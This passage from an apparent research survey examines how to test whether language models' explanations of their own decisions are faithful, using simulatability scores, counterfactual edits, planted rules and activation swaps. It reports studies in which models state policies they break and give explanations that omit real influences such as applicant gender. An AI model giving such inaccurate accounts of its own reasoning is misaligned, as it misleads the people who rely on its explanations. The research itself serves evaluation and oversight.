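A tester can adapt the same score to a written algorithm for a whole task. The predictor first uses some of the model's earlier decisions to predict its answers to new cases, then predicts them again with the algorithm as well. If the algorithm is code, an interpreter can make the second set of predictions. The tester should also repeat the second run with an algorithm that another model has inferred from the same decisions, which corresponds to swapping explanations. The results suggest that the first model had information about itself only if its own algorithm leads to better predictions than the inferred one.

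Suppose a predictor who has seen some of the lender's decisions correctly predicts 80 per cent of decisions on new applications without the income rule and 98 per cent with it. NSG is then 18/20, or 90 per cent. In the town where income is unrelated to postcode, the predictor might get 60 per cent right without the rule but only 50 per cent with it. NSG would then be −10/40, or −25 per cent. Both tests use the same rule and the same model, so a score means little unless the tester also reports how the cases were chosen.

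*Self-CTRL* (2026), a study of training models to make their behaviour and their stated rules agree, has already used NSG for rules. In that study, training a Llama model to behave as its vague rules described made it easier to predict even for someone who hadn't seen the rules. The accuracy of such predictions rose from 73.0 to 78.5 per cent, so the rules had less to add and NSG fell. Even if a model followed an obvious rule perfectly, the rule would score close to zero because anyone would have guessed it. NSG should therefore appear beside plain agreement, which would be high in that case.

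An audit of safety policies shows what can go wrong without such a comparison. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026) asked four models when they would refuse requests in 45 categories, then checked how often their behaviour matched their answers. The average consistency was 0.80 for o4-mini, 0.545 for GPT-4.1, 0.294 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 0.245 for Llama 3.3 70B. The score for o4-mini leaves out 13 categories for which it gave no testable rule.

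These figures show that a model can state a policy and often break it. They are weaker evidence about whether o4-mini knows its own policy. All the mismatches occurred on one set of plainly harmful requests, where Mittal assumed that every testable rule, strict or lenient, predicted a refusal. A model that refused everything would have scored perfectly on that set, whichever of those rules it had stated.

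### Necessary and sufficient factors

Many explanations name the factors behind an answer without giving a rule that combines them. A tester can still check whether each factor is *necessary* or *sufficient*. A factor is necessary if changing it would change the answer, and sufficient if keeping it while removing the other information that could vary would preserve the answer.

An explanation can be true of a case and still mislead about what would happen if the case were altered. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family that applies for public housing in the United States. Its assets are over the limit and it also owns a suitable home, and either fact is enough to bar it. A language model explained the refusal by citing the assets. That was true, but if the family reduced its assets and applied again, the authority would still refuse it because of the home.

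In this case each fact is sufficient and neither is necessary, so if a tester changes a factor the model has named and the answer stays the same, the model may still have given a true reason. If the rules barred only families with both facts, changing either one would change the answer. The tester therefore first has to work out what the whole algorithm predicts, including its "and"s and "or"s. The situation is common where rules overlap. In six of the seven rule systems Arunkumar V examined, at least 95 per cent of refusals with several independent reasons could not have been reversed by correcting any single reason.

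Pawar and colleagues measured necessity and sufficiency in their advisor and risk-rating tasks, where each model chose its three most influential factors from a fixed list. To score a factor for necessity, they changed it, asked the model again three times, and recorded how often the answer changed. To score it for sufficiency, they kept the factor, blanked out or removed the others, and recorded how often the answer stayed the same.

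They then calculated the correlation between the model's ranking of its three factors and their ranking by measured score. They also checked how often a factor the model hadn't named scored higher than the weakest one it had named. The figures are averages over eight models, four of which are GPT-5.4 at different levels of reasoning effort.

| | Advisors, necessity | Advisors, sufficiency | Risk, necessity | Risk, sufficiency |
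|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | 0.349 | 0.354 | 0.431 | 0.580 |
| Unnamed factor scored higher (%) | 57.6 | 58.1 | 25.8 | 8.9 |

The correlations are positive but modest, so the models' rankings contain some information about what influenced them. The second row probably makes the models look worse than they are, especially for the advisors. For them, it compares the highest of 15 scores with the lowest of three, and each score comes from only three trials. Even if all 18 factors mattered equally, chance would usually put one of the 15 above the lowest of the three.

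The omissions were still sometimes large. In the advisor task, the strongest factor the model didn't name had an average necessity score of 0.698, compared with 0.731 for the factor it ranked first, 0.583 for the second and 0.482 for the third. More reasoning seemed to help with sufficiency. GPT-5.4 left out a factor with a higher sufficiency score in 76 per cent of the advisor cases when it didn't reason before answering, and in 40 per cent at the highest reasoning setting.

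### Influences that go unmentioned

A factor can influence a model's answers even if changing it doesn't always reverse them. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 to choose between two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74 per cent of the time. When they swapped only the sexes, making the woman 54 and the man 26, it chose the woman 70 per cent of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and character, but never gender.

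A single trial of each version could easily have missed this, because the model sometimes chose the man. Matton and colleagues therefore compare the probabilities of the answers before and after a change. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the probabilities are the same and grows as they move apart. If p is the probability of each answer before the change and q its probability afterwards, the divergence is

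D = Σ q × ln(q / p)

For the nurses, the first candidate's probability rose from 0.26 to 0.70 and the second's fell from 0.74 to 0.30. D is therefore 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74), or about 0.42.

To apply this to a whole set of questions, they had another language model list the concepts in each question and rewrite the question with one concept changed or removed. They defined faithfulness as the correlation between each concept's effect on the answers and how often the explanations presented it as a reason. Besides hidden social bias, they found that three models' explanations left out the influence of safety measures and were sometimes misleading about which evidence had affected answers to medical questions.

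Unlike a test of only the named factors, this method can reveal what a model has left out. In the lender's case, it would show that postcode has a large effect but is never mentioned, and that income is mentioned often but has no effect. A tester can apply the same comparison to a written algorithm by changing the facts it ignores as well as those it uses.

### Unrealistic cases and changes of wording

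Changing one fact at a time can produce cases that make no sense. When Mayne and colleagues applied the method from *Walk the Talk?* to their own data, it produced a patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later, and a company executive earning less than $3,000 a month. A model's answer to an impossible case may show how it handles contradictions but little about how it treats real patients.

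Comparing real records avoids impossible cases, but facts that go together in life also go together in the records, so few real pairs will separate a postcode rule from an income rule. When two facts differ within a pair, it can also be unclear which one mattered. In one pair from the census data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned over $50,000, and that a black divorced woman with the same job and education did not. Its explanation of the first answer mentioned neither race nor marital status, so it left out something that mattered, but the pair can't show which one.

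For a written algorithm, a sensible compromise is to search the real records for cases where the rival rules disagree, and to edit records only when there are too few such cases. High earners in the wrong postcode, for example, are rare but exist. If an edit would make a case contradictory, the tester can change the related facts too, but should then check that the rival rules still predict different answers.

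*From Plausible to Actionable*, the July 2026 position paper, objects more broadly to tests that alter the input. Since even a comma can change a language model's answer, a new answer after an edit doesn't prove that the edited fact mattered. The model may also refuse an input that reads unnaturally, or ignore the input and answer from information learned in training. Some models still classify the sentiment of a text after every word that conveys sentiment has been removed. The paper concludes that existing tests of this kind are unsuitable for evaluating self-explanations.

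A tester can measure how much wording alone affects the answers. Suppose changing the income on 100 applications changes 14 answers. If rewording the same applications without changing any fact changes 11, income has little effect beyond that of rewording. If rewording changes only one, income probably matters. This control follows the position paper's recommendation to treat sensitivity to wording as a separate source of variation.

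Pawar and colleagues ran something close to this control. When they replaced the passage behind a model's top-ranked risk with one from a contrasting category of risk, the rating changed 70.6 per cent of the time. When the new passage came from the same category, the rating still changed 31.1 per cent of the time. An algorithm that uses only the category would predict no change in the second case. The second rate is too high to ignore, although some of those changes may have been justified, since two passages in the same category can differ in severity.

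That a model may ignore the input is a weaker objection. If a model names a fact as its reason and gives the same answer when that fact is removed, then either other reasons were enough to produce the answer or the explanation was wrong. The position paper accepts that such a result can be evidence against the explanation.

### Failures that an average hides

An explanation method can do well on average and badly on the cases that matter most. In the experiment by Mayne and colleagues, NSG averaged 42.8 per cent on the diabetes cases and 6.0 per cent on the moral dilemmas. For Gemma 3 12B, NSG was 33.7 per cent overall and −30.4 per cent on the dilemmas, so someone predicting its moral choices would have done better without its explanations. The researchers warn that an average may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case.

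It therefore helps to report results separately for each kind of case and check which changes cause errors. In the breast cancer data, all five predictors were wrong 1.83 times as often when only one of the two records showed radiation therapy. A tester who found this pattern for a written algorithm would know which step to examine first.

Finding rare failures also takes many cases. If an algorithm fails on 1 per cent of cases, the tester needs a random sample of 299 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding a failure. Even then, the result applies only to cases like those in the sample. A rule that the model stops following when an application mentions a particular employer could pass thousands of tests if none of the test applications mentioned that employer.

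### Whether an explanation that helps prediction is faithful

Mayne and colleagues assume that a faithful explanation should make the model's answers to similar cases easier to predict. They treat an NSG of 100 per cent as perfect faithfulness. Earlier methods such as LIME also use predictive accuracy to judge the simple formula they fit to a model's answers.

The principle that faithful explanations help prediction is reasonable, but an explanation can help prediction without being faithful. The income rule, for example, predicts most of the lender's decisions from a fact that the model doesn't use. Similarly, when explanations were swapped between models, one that Claude wrote for its own answer improved predictions of GPT-5.2, although Claude had no access to GPT-5.2's reasoning. The two models may reason alike, in which case the explanation might be true of both, but we can't tell that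 from the improved predictions.

An explanation can also be faithful without helping a reader predict the model's answers. Chen and colleagues give the example of a complete list of a model's internal numbers, which describes the model perfectly but is useless to a human reader. In one of the self-driving dilemmas, GPT-5.2 wrote that the two outcomes were equivalent and that it had picked one arbitrarily. If that was true, the explanation was faithful, but nobody could have used it to predict the choice. Testing whether the choice was arbitrary would require asking the same question many times.

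A third possibility is that the explanation is accurate but incomplete. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a short account in words can't include every influence on an answer, and that researchers sometimes call an explanation unfaithful when it is only incomplete. An explanation may contain enough for an observer to predict the answer and still omit a hint in the prompt that affected the model. Whether such an omission is acceptable depends on what the explanation is for. A lender could accept an algorithm that omitted the model's slight preference for round numbers, but not one that omitted its use of the applicant's postcode.

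*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes simulatability as a measure of how useful an explanation is to an observer, not of its internal faithfulness, and warns that a language model acting as predictor can predict the answers without using the explanation. A high score on ordinary cases seems to show usefulness rather than faithfulness. The evidence is stronger when the tester has chosen cases on which plausible rival rules disagree, and the model's own algorithm predicts its answers there better than an outsider's guess does. An algorithm that passes this test probably includes facts that the answers depend on, though the model may use those facts in different steps from the ones it wrote down. It is hard to say how often a passing algorithm is the right one for models like GPT-5.2, because nobody knows their real rules. Researchers can find out only with models in which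 they have planted a rule.

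## Trying the tests on models whose rule is known

A test of faithfulness can wrongly accept an algorithm that the model doesn't use, or wrongly reject one that it does. Nobody can count these errors for an ordinary model, because its real rule is unknown.

Researchers get round this by training a model to follow a rule they have chosen. Suppose they train one copy of the lender's model until it approves applicants by postcode alone, and another until it approves them by income alone. A good test should accept a postcode algorithm for the first copy and reject it for the second.

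Researchers usually plant a rule by *fine-tuning*, which means training an already trained model further, here on inputs paired with the rule's answers. They can also put the rule in the prompt or add code that alters the model's output. Added code does exactly what its author wrote. Fine-tuning gives less certainty about which rule the model follows, because it only adjusts the model until its answers match, and more than one rule may give those answers.

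### Following a rule without being able to state it

Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans described an early collection of such rules, ArticulateRules, in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (2024). They did most of the work by June 2023, so the models they tested are old. Each input is a string of five words or digits, and the model has to label it "True" or "False". The rule might be that the string contains the word "lizard", ends with a certain word, or has its words in alphabetical order. The collection has 29 rule templates, most with blanks for different words.

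The researchers also altered the inputs in 15 ways to determine which rule a model had learned. They put words in capitals, swapped in synonyms and common misspellings, inserted spaces inside words, or replaced the whole string with an instruction to label it "True". If every example is in lower case, only an input containing "DOG" can show whether a model that looks for "dog" also accepts "DOG".

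In the first experiment, the prompt contained 64 labelled examples, and the model had to label a new string or, separately, state the rule. For each model, Sherburn and colleagues picked the three templates, out of 29, on which it labelled ordinary strings best, so the results don't measure success across all 29. GPT-4 labelled all the ordinary strings and 93 per cent of the altered ones correctly, and it stated the rule correctly in 72 per cent of attempts (69 of 96). GPT-3 labelled almost as well (99 and 90 per cent) but stated the rule correctly in only 7 per cent of attempts (7 of 96).

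GPT-4's score is also weak evidence that it could describe its own process, because it could see the labelled examples when it stated the rule. It could have worked the rule out from them, as an outsider would. The researchers found that a person needs only 16 examples to deduce any rule in the collection.

In the second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to follow known rules. They trained it on 300 ordinary examples, kept ten templates on which it then made no mistakes, and trained it on 500 altered strings as well. For all ten templates, it then labelled more than 90 per cent of both ordinary and altered strings correctly. But when they asked it to state the rules, it got none right in 200 attempts.

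They then trained the model on correct statements of the other rules, and it still never correctly stated seven of the ten. Its highest accuracy on any of the remaining three was 40 per cent. The model often named the right word but gave the wrong rule. When the rule was that the string contains "broke", for example, it answered that "broke" is in fourth position and not capitalised.

Offering two statements to choose from made the task easier, but the scores varied oddly with the rule. Before the training on statements, GPT-3 chose correctly 84 per cent of the time when the rule was that the string contains two given words, but only 8 per cent of the time when the rule was that it does *not* start with a given word. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so something about the wrong statement must have led the model to choose it in the second case. Sherburn and colleagues warn that a model could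 also do well on this task simply by choosing whichever statement most resembles the examples.

They suggest, but didn't test, that fine-tuning may have done little more than attach a simple classifier to the last stage of GPT-3's computation, where the model couldn't describe it.

### The rule planted and the rule learned

A model can label every test string correctly without using the planted rule. In an example from Sherburn and colleagues, the planted rule is "contains the word 'lizard'", but the model has learned "contains the word 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'". Since "zyrpluk" is a made-up word, no test string will contain it, so both rules will give every test string the same label. If the model wrote down the longer rule, it would be describing its own rule correctly, but an examiner using the planted rule as the answer key would mark it wrong.

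The example is far-fetched, but one of their checks found real differences of this kind. They repeated the training with one type of alteration left out, then tested the model on that type. When they left out strings with formatting marks, such as asterisks around a word, accuracy on those strings exceeded 90 per cent for only three of the ten rules. For "contains a given word and a digit" it was 50 per cent. A one-line statement of the rule doesn't specify whether a word in asterisks still counts as that word, and the model had evidently learned a different convention from the researchers' own.

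Sherburn and colleagues therefore gave credit for any rule that described the model's labels over a wide range of strings, whether or not it was the planted one. They read 200 of the 480 statements from the first experiment, and hundreds from the second, and found no correct alternatives. So GPT-3's failures don't seem to be the result of overly strict grading.

### Preferences that models could report

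A better solution is to measure what the model actually learned and compare its account with that. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, did this with GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini. They invented 100 characters, each of whom chooses between two things of one kind. Macbeth, for instance, chooses between flats. The two options always differ on the same five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. For each attribute the researchers drew a random weight w between −100 and 100, and the character prefers the option with the higher total

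w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

where each x is the option's value on that attribute, scaled to a common range. They fine-tuned the models on 50 choices by each character. The examples contained the choices but never the weights.

The models then made 50 new choices for each character, and the researchers used regression to estimate the weights behind them. These learned weights correlated with the planted ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini, so the models had learned something close to the planted rule but not identical. In separate conversations, where the models couldn't see their choices, the researchers asked them how heavily they had weighted each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the learned ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini.

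Common sense can't explain this, because a random weight is as likely to favour low ceilings as high ones. As a check, the researchers asked the same question of the versions of the models that had not been fine-tuned, and their reports correlated with the learned weights at only 0.10 and −0.01.

It is easier to see how good a correlation of 0.54 is by treating the reported weights as an algorithm and running it. If the attributes vary independently and by similar amounts, two sets of weights with correlation r will pick the same option in a share of cases of roughly

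1 − arccos(r)/π

which gives 68 per cent for 0.54. Tossing a coin would give 50 per cent. This is only a rough conversion, since the published correlation pools all the characters, but it suggests that the reports contained real information and would still get about one choice in three wrong. When the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters, the correlation for the other half rose to about 0.75.

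Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models looked inward. Learning to choose in a certain way may also have taught the models to describe themselves that way. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets a stricter standard for introspection. The report must depend on internal states that nobody could infer from the input, and the model must represent something about those states, not merely be affected by them. Reports drawn from stored self-knowledge would not meet this standard.

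A stored description can still be correct about the model's general rule. It is less useful for explaining a single answer, because it won't show whether the model departed from its usual weights in that case.

### Guessing the rule

*LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning*, published in February 2026, tested procedures instead of weights. The researchers trained two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, to answer without writing out their reasoning, then asked them to explain what they had done. The four tasks were sorting numbers, looking things up in a pair of tables, playing a board game invented for the study, and solving chess puzzles.

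The table task shows how to plant a step as well as a rule. One table gives a number for each of several Greek letters, and the other gives a colour for each number. Given two letters, the model has to name a colour. If alpha is 9 and delta is 4, it must subtract the smaller number from the larger and look up the colour for 5. The instructions never mention subtraction, and every puzzle has new tables, so the model can't memorise the answers. The researchers think the model has to compute the difference, so an explanation that omits this step would be incomplete. An unexpected explanation of a chess move might still be true, because there are many ways to arrive at a good move.

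Both models improved at all four tasks, but their explanations of chess and the board game did not. In the board game, a piece can capture only when it starts from a "hot" square. One explanation instead referred to the square between the two pieces, which has nothing to do with the rules. When the researchers let the models reason in writing while learning this game, both learned to play it but not to state its rules. The models did better at explaining how they sorted numbers, though they sometimes described the order as alphabetical.

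The most useful result for anyone testing a written algorithm came from a variant of the table task in which the model had to add the two numbers. After training, the model named the addition rule a substantial fraction of the time, but the model from before training named it about as often. Addition is an obvious guess for a rule that combines two numbers, so naming it after training was weak evidence that the model was reporting what it had learned.

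A tester can correct for this using the formula that Mayne and colleagues used for NSG, with the share of correct statements before training as the baseline. For example, a rise from 40 to 43 per cent is a gain of 5 per cent, though 43 per cent might have seemed respectable by itself. Unusual rules are better for these experiments because fewer correct statements will be lucky guesses. The sorting result has the same weakness as the addition result, because increasing order is the obvious first guess and the model could see the sorted list when it gave its explanation.

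Singh and colleagues found a similar problem in a test of introspection. Earlier researchers had derived labels from a model's internal activations and taken the model's success at predicting the labels as a sign that it could observe those activations. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers that received only the input, and these predicted the labels about as well as the model did.

### Why some models could state what they had learned

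The results of these studies differ partly because the questions took different forms. Plunkett and colleagues gave their models the names of five attributes and asked for five numbers, while the other models had to put a whole rule into words. GPT-4 always chose the right statement when given two, but produced it unaided in only 72 per cent of attempts. However, GPT-4o couldn't have inferred random weights from the names of the attributes, so the easy format can't explain its reports.

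A preference may also be easier to report than a procedure. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which models trained to make risky choices could describe themselves as risk-seeking, even when the training could only add one fixed set of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal values. A disposition that simple might affect what a model writes about itself as readily as it affects what the model chooses. A procedure such as looking up two numbers, subtracting them and looking up the result has several steps, and a description has to get all of them right.

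Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) made the cleanest comparison in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, because they kept the task the same and varied the model and the training. They planted random preferences in five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. All five learned to choose well, with a correlation of about 0.9 between the planted weights and those estimated from their choices. Only the largest showed signs of learning to report its weights.

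A version of the largest model with better training settings learned the planted weights before it could report them accurately. At an early checkpoint, the learned weights correlated with the planted ones at 0.82, but the reports correlated with the learned weights at only 0.25. At a later checkpoint the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. By the rough conversion above, the reported weights would have reproduced about 58 per cent of the model's choices at the first checkpoint and 81 per cent at the second. A reproducibility test would therefore have distinguished the poor reports from the good ones. This works here because the options are random, so no attribute stands in for another as postcode does for income.

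How accurately a model reports its weights depends on which layers, the successive stages of its computation, are trained, as well as on its size. The model with 14 billion parameters couldn't report its weights accurately when the researchers trained all 40 layers, but its reports were markedly better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that a model can report a preference only if the preference is stored early enough for the later layers that produce descriptions to use it.

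The models in the February study may have been too small, or their training too narrow. They did worse on slight variations of what they had practised, such as inserting a number into a sorted list, and long training on chess damaged gpt-oss-20b's ability to write sensibly about chess. Plunkett and colleagues, by contrast, trained on 100 kinds of choice at once. The studies differ in too many ways to say how much each difference contributed, but the Qwen3 results suggest that whether a model can state a rule depends on how it learned the rule as well as on what the rule is.

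In the text games of *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026), models that stated the hidden rules better also tended to play more efficiently, with a rank correlation of 0.54 over 48 combinations of model and task. The correlation for people was 0.85. But some models may have played well by retrieving examples they had already seen, in which case they had no general rule to state.

### Planted flaws in clinical models

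In all of these studies the model described itself. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested how well a language model could describe a different model from that model's answers alone. They trained eight models on data from a large stroke trial, using 25 facts recorded about each patient at the start. The models predicted either death or a combined outcome of death or dependence on others, within six months. Liu and Yang then made three flawed copies of each model, making 32 in all.

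Each flaw was a piece of code that changed the prediction. One type made the model underestimate the risk for a particular group, such as women with a certain kind of stroke. A second reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and a third added an abrupt jump at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay. Flaws of the first and third types changed the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), by 1, where p is the predicted risk. Lowering the log-odds by 1 turns a risk of 50 per cent into one of about 27 per cent.

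OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times. It could send invented patients to the model and see the predictions, but could not see the code or learn which models had flaws. It had to list any problems and write a *surrogate*, a formula that imitates the model. Liu and Yang measured the imitation on later patients with

R² = 1 − Σ(f − s)² / Σ(f − m)²

where f is the model's log-odds for a patient, s is the surrogate's, and m is the average of f. A perfect imitation scores 1, and always predicting the average scores 0. The surrogates averaged 0.976, compared with 0.959 for a simpler formula that the researchers fitted themselves.

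GPT-6 Astra also reported the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 audits of flawed models. The results by type of model show that the two achievements were largely unrelated.

| Type of clinical model | Mean R² of surrogates | Flawed models whose flaw GPT-6 Astra found |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.995 | 5 of 6 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.990 | 6 of 6 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.977 | 6 of 6 |
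| Neural network | 0.941 | 6 of 6 |

It missed only one flaw, which was in the type of model it imitated best. One missed flaw is too few to show that close imitation never helps. That flaw was also the smallest of the reversals, which probably matters more than the type of model.

A high R² doesn't guarantee that an auditor has noticed a flaw, because ignoring the flaw can add little to a surrogate's average error. The missed flaw reversed the effect of a visuospatial disorder, which changed the log-odds by 0.58 for 18 per cent of patients. A surrogate that was perfect except for ignoring this flaw would have an average squared error of 0.18 × 0.58², or about 0.06. If the model's log-odds had a variance of 1.5, R² would still be 0.96, above the 0.95 that Liu and Yang set as their standard. Alternatively, the surrogate may have included the reversed effect and GPT-6 Astra may not have recognised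 it as a mistake.

The surrogates were hard to read, with a median of 128 terms, and the lists of problems were long. Of the 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60 per cent failed the check. Most of the failures described something real but smaller than the threshold, usually a small step in a tree-based model. In 15 per cent of the checkable reports, the researchers couldn't find what was described. GPT-6 Astra reported problems in 21 of the 24 audits of models with no planted flaw, but it listed the planted flaw first in 68 of the 69 audits that found it.

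The researchers wrote a script to find the flaws, and it found all 24, but they knew which three types to look for. The instructions to GPT-6 Astra named the same three types, so the study doesn't show how well the model would find a flaw of a type it hadn't been told about.

An outsider with no knowledge of the models' inner workings achieved an R² of 0.976. For the two unflawed neural networks, giving GPT-6 Astra all the internal weights raised R² only from 0.947 to 0.951. So a model's written algorithm is a sign of self-knowledge only if it imitates the model better than an outsider's algorithm does. But these clinical models have only 25 inputs, and an outsider would find it much harder to imitate a language model reading free text.

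### Ranking the tests themselves

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) uses planted knowledge to compare tests directly. It creates two versions of a model that give the same answer for different reasons. For example, one version might be changed to treat Berlin as the capital of France, and the other to treat London as the capital. Both should then answer "no" when asked whether Paris is the capital of France. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" would be faithful for the first version but not for the second.

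They give both explanations to the test, along with the first version of the model, and see which gets the higher score. *Causal diagnosticity* is the share of pairs on which the faithful explanation wins:

D = (number of pairs with F(faithful) > F(unfaithful)) / (number of pairs)

where F is the score that the test assigns. A test that assigned scores at random, without ties, would get 0.5.

Zaman and Srivastava tried seven tests on four tasks with two models, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Most of the tests were designed for *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The table gives the lowest and highest of the eight results for each test. They also applied CC-SHAP to explanations written after the answer, but the table gives only its chain-of-thought results.

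| Test | What counts against the explanation | Range of D |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | Rewording the reasoning changes the answer | 0.509–0.609 |
| Adding mistakes | Inserting an error leaves the answer the same | 0.405–0.599 |
| Early answering | Cutting the reasoning short leaves the answer the same | 0.286–0.752 |
| Filler tokens | Replacing the reasoning with dots leaves the answer the same | 0.266–0.824 |
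| CC-SHAP | Different input words influence the answer and the explanation | 0.318–0.939 |
| Simulatability | The explanation doesn't help a second model predict the answer | 0.005–0.077 |
| Counterfactual edits | An inserted word changes the answer and the explanation omits it | 0.000 |

No test was reliably better than chance on every task and model. Paraphrasing was the most consistent, scoring above 0.5 all eight times, but only five of those scores were too high to attribute to luck. CC-SHAP did extremely well on one task with Gemma but worse than chance on the same task with Qwen. None of the tests clearly beat chance on questions that require several steps of reasoning, which are the most like a written algorithm.

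The scores near zero are mostly a product of the formula, which counts a tie as a failure. The last two tests usually give both explanations the same score. Suppose a test ties on 98 pairs out of 100 and gets one of the other two right. D is 0.01, though the test has shown no preference for unfaithful explanations. If a tie counted as half a success, D would be 0.5. The low scores show that these tests can seldom tell the two explanations apart. They don't apply to the version of simulatability that Mayne and colleagues used, in which the second model predicts answers to altered cases.

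The answer key may be wrong here too. In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava edited the models by putting new facts in the prompt, and they wrote the explanations themselves. To check that the edits had worked, they measured whether the edited model predicted the text of the supposedly faithful explanation better than that of the unfaithful one. It nearly always did on the simple factual questions, but less than half the time on the analogy task. CC-SHAP's high score of 0.939 comes from the analogy task, so it is hard to interpret.

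The same method could rank tests of written algorithms. One copy of the lender's model uses postcode and the other uses income. If each copy follows its rule exactly, and a tester compares both algorithms with the postcode copy on 100 ordinary applications, the postcode algorithm will match every answer and the income algorithm about 98. The reproducibility test will therefore rank the two correctly unless the sample contains no application on which they differ, which gives the test a D of about 0.87. That is far better than anything in the table, but a tester with an ordinary model usually has only one algorithm to judge. If it is the income algorithm, 98 per cent will look like a strong result unless the tester also tries applications from the town where income is unrelated to postcode.

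### From planted rules to ordinary ones

If a test can't recognise a rule that researchers already know, they have no reason to trust it when they don't know the rule. Passing justifies some trust, but mainly for rules like those tested. The planted rules in these studies are recently learned and short, most of them a single sentence. An ordinary answer from a language model may come from many overlapping influences that nobody could state so briefly.

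Plunkett and colleagues also tested preferences they hadn't planted, by asking the models to choose for 100 new characters. These choices depended on whatever the models already assumed about the characters. Before any training in reporting, the reported weights correlated with those estimated from the choices at 0.46 and 0.40, not much below the figures for planted weights. But guessing could explain the match. A model might pick the larger flat because most people would, and guess that size mattered in its choice because it matters to most people. Its report would then match its choice without showing self-knowledge. Atkinson and colleagues suggest this explanation for the moderately accurate reports their models gave before any preferences had been planted. Accurate reports of planted preferences are therefore stronger evidence of self-knowledge, although users want to know about the unplanted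 ones.

Experimenters can narrow the gap by planting rules that resemble the ones they suspect, in the same model if possible. The planted rules should include some with small effects and some that combine conditions. Experimenters should also keep the type of rule secret from whoever runs the test.

Even if a test's error rates were the same for ordinary behaviour as for planted rules, the chance that a passing algorithm is right would depend on how many of the algorithms tested are right. Suppose experiments with planted rules show that a test accepts 90 per cent of right algorithms and 10 per cent of wrong ones. If half of the algorithms that models write about their ordinary behaviour are right, 90 per cent of those that pass will be right. If only one in ten is right, then out of 100 algorithms the test will accept 9 of the 10 right ones and 9 of the 90 wrong ones, so only half of those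 that pass will be right. Nobody knows which of these cases is closer to the truth for today's models, and experiments with planted rules can't measure this.

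## Comparing the algorithm's steps with the model's internal computation

Even an algorithm that predicts a model's answers to carefully altered cases may not describe the model's steps. To find out, a tester has to examine the computation between the input and the answer.

Das and colleagues compared an algorithm with a smaller model's replies, which they call "intrinsic reasoning". Those replies were also output text, so the comparison didn't examine the model's internal computation. Even a perfect match might only mean that the algorithm and the replies both resemble the same textbook account of sentiment analysis.

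### Swapping one quantity

For each token, a language model computes a long list of numbers, called *activations*, and revises the list in every layer. The numbers are not labelled, so a tester first has to restate the algorithm as quantities that each have a definite value for every input.

Column addition, the method children learn at school, makes a good example because all its intermediate values are known. Number the columns from the right, starting at 0. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the digits in column i, and cᵢ is the carry into it, then

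rᵢ = aᵢ + bᵢ + cᵢ

yᵢ = rᵢ mod 10

cᵢ₊₁ = ⌊rᵢ / 10⌋

Here rᵢ is the column's total, yᵢ is its last digit, which goes into the answer, and cᵢ₊₁ is the carry into the next column. For 17 + 25, the units come to 12, so we write 2 and carry 1. The tens are then 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, and the answer is 42.

Suppose a tester suspects that certain activations hold the carry. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods of locating such quantities, describes how to check. The tester runs the model on a sum with no carry, such as 30 + 47, and copies the suspected activations into the run on 17 + 25. If they hold the carry, the model should now add the tens as 1 + 2 + 0 and answer 32 instead of 42. Changing activations to see how the answer responds is called an *internal intervention*. The score is the share of such pairs of sums on which the altered model gives the same answer as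 the algorithm with its carry changed in the same way.

This is a demanding prediction, because a model that adds correctly is otherwise unlikely to answer 32. Editing the sum can't isolate the carry. If we change 17 + 25 to 10 + 25, the carry disappears, but every correct method of adding gives 35, so the new answer doesn't show which method the model used. Internal interventions can provide evidence that tests of answers can't, because two methods that always give the same answers can still respond differently when somebody changes a value halfway through.

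### Finding the right activations

The simplest intervention copies all the activations for one token, but this usually changes several quantities at once. At the last token in the last layer, it is certain to succeed but gives no evidence for the algorithm, because it only replaces one answer with another. *Distributed alignment search* swaps only certain combinations of activations. It learns from example pairs which combinations make the model respond as the algorithm predicts, and the tester then tries those swaps on new pairs.

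Mueller and colleagues had some success with this method on multiple-choice questions. They guessed that models first work out the position of the right option, then look up its letter. For example, suppose one question has options A to D and the right answer is D, while in a second question the right answer is the second option, labelled Q. Moving the position from the second question into the first should make the model answer B, and moving the letter should make it answer Q.

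At the best layer, the position swap gave the predicted answer 91 per cent of the time for Llama 3.1 8B, 93 per cent for Gemma 2 2B and 100 per cent for Qwen 2.5 0.5B. So if one of these models wrote that it finds the right option and then reads off its letter, the tester would have good evidence for that part of its account, though the account would still leave out how the model finds the right option.

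### Readable but unused

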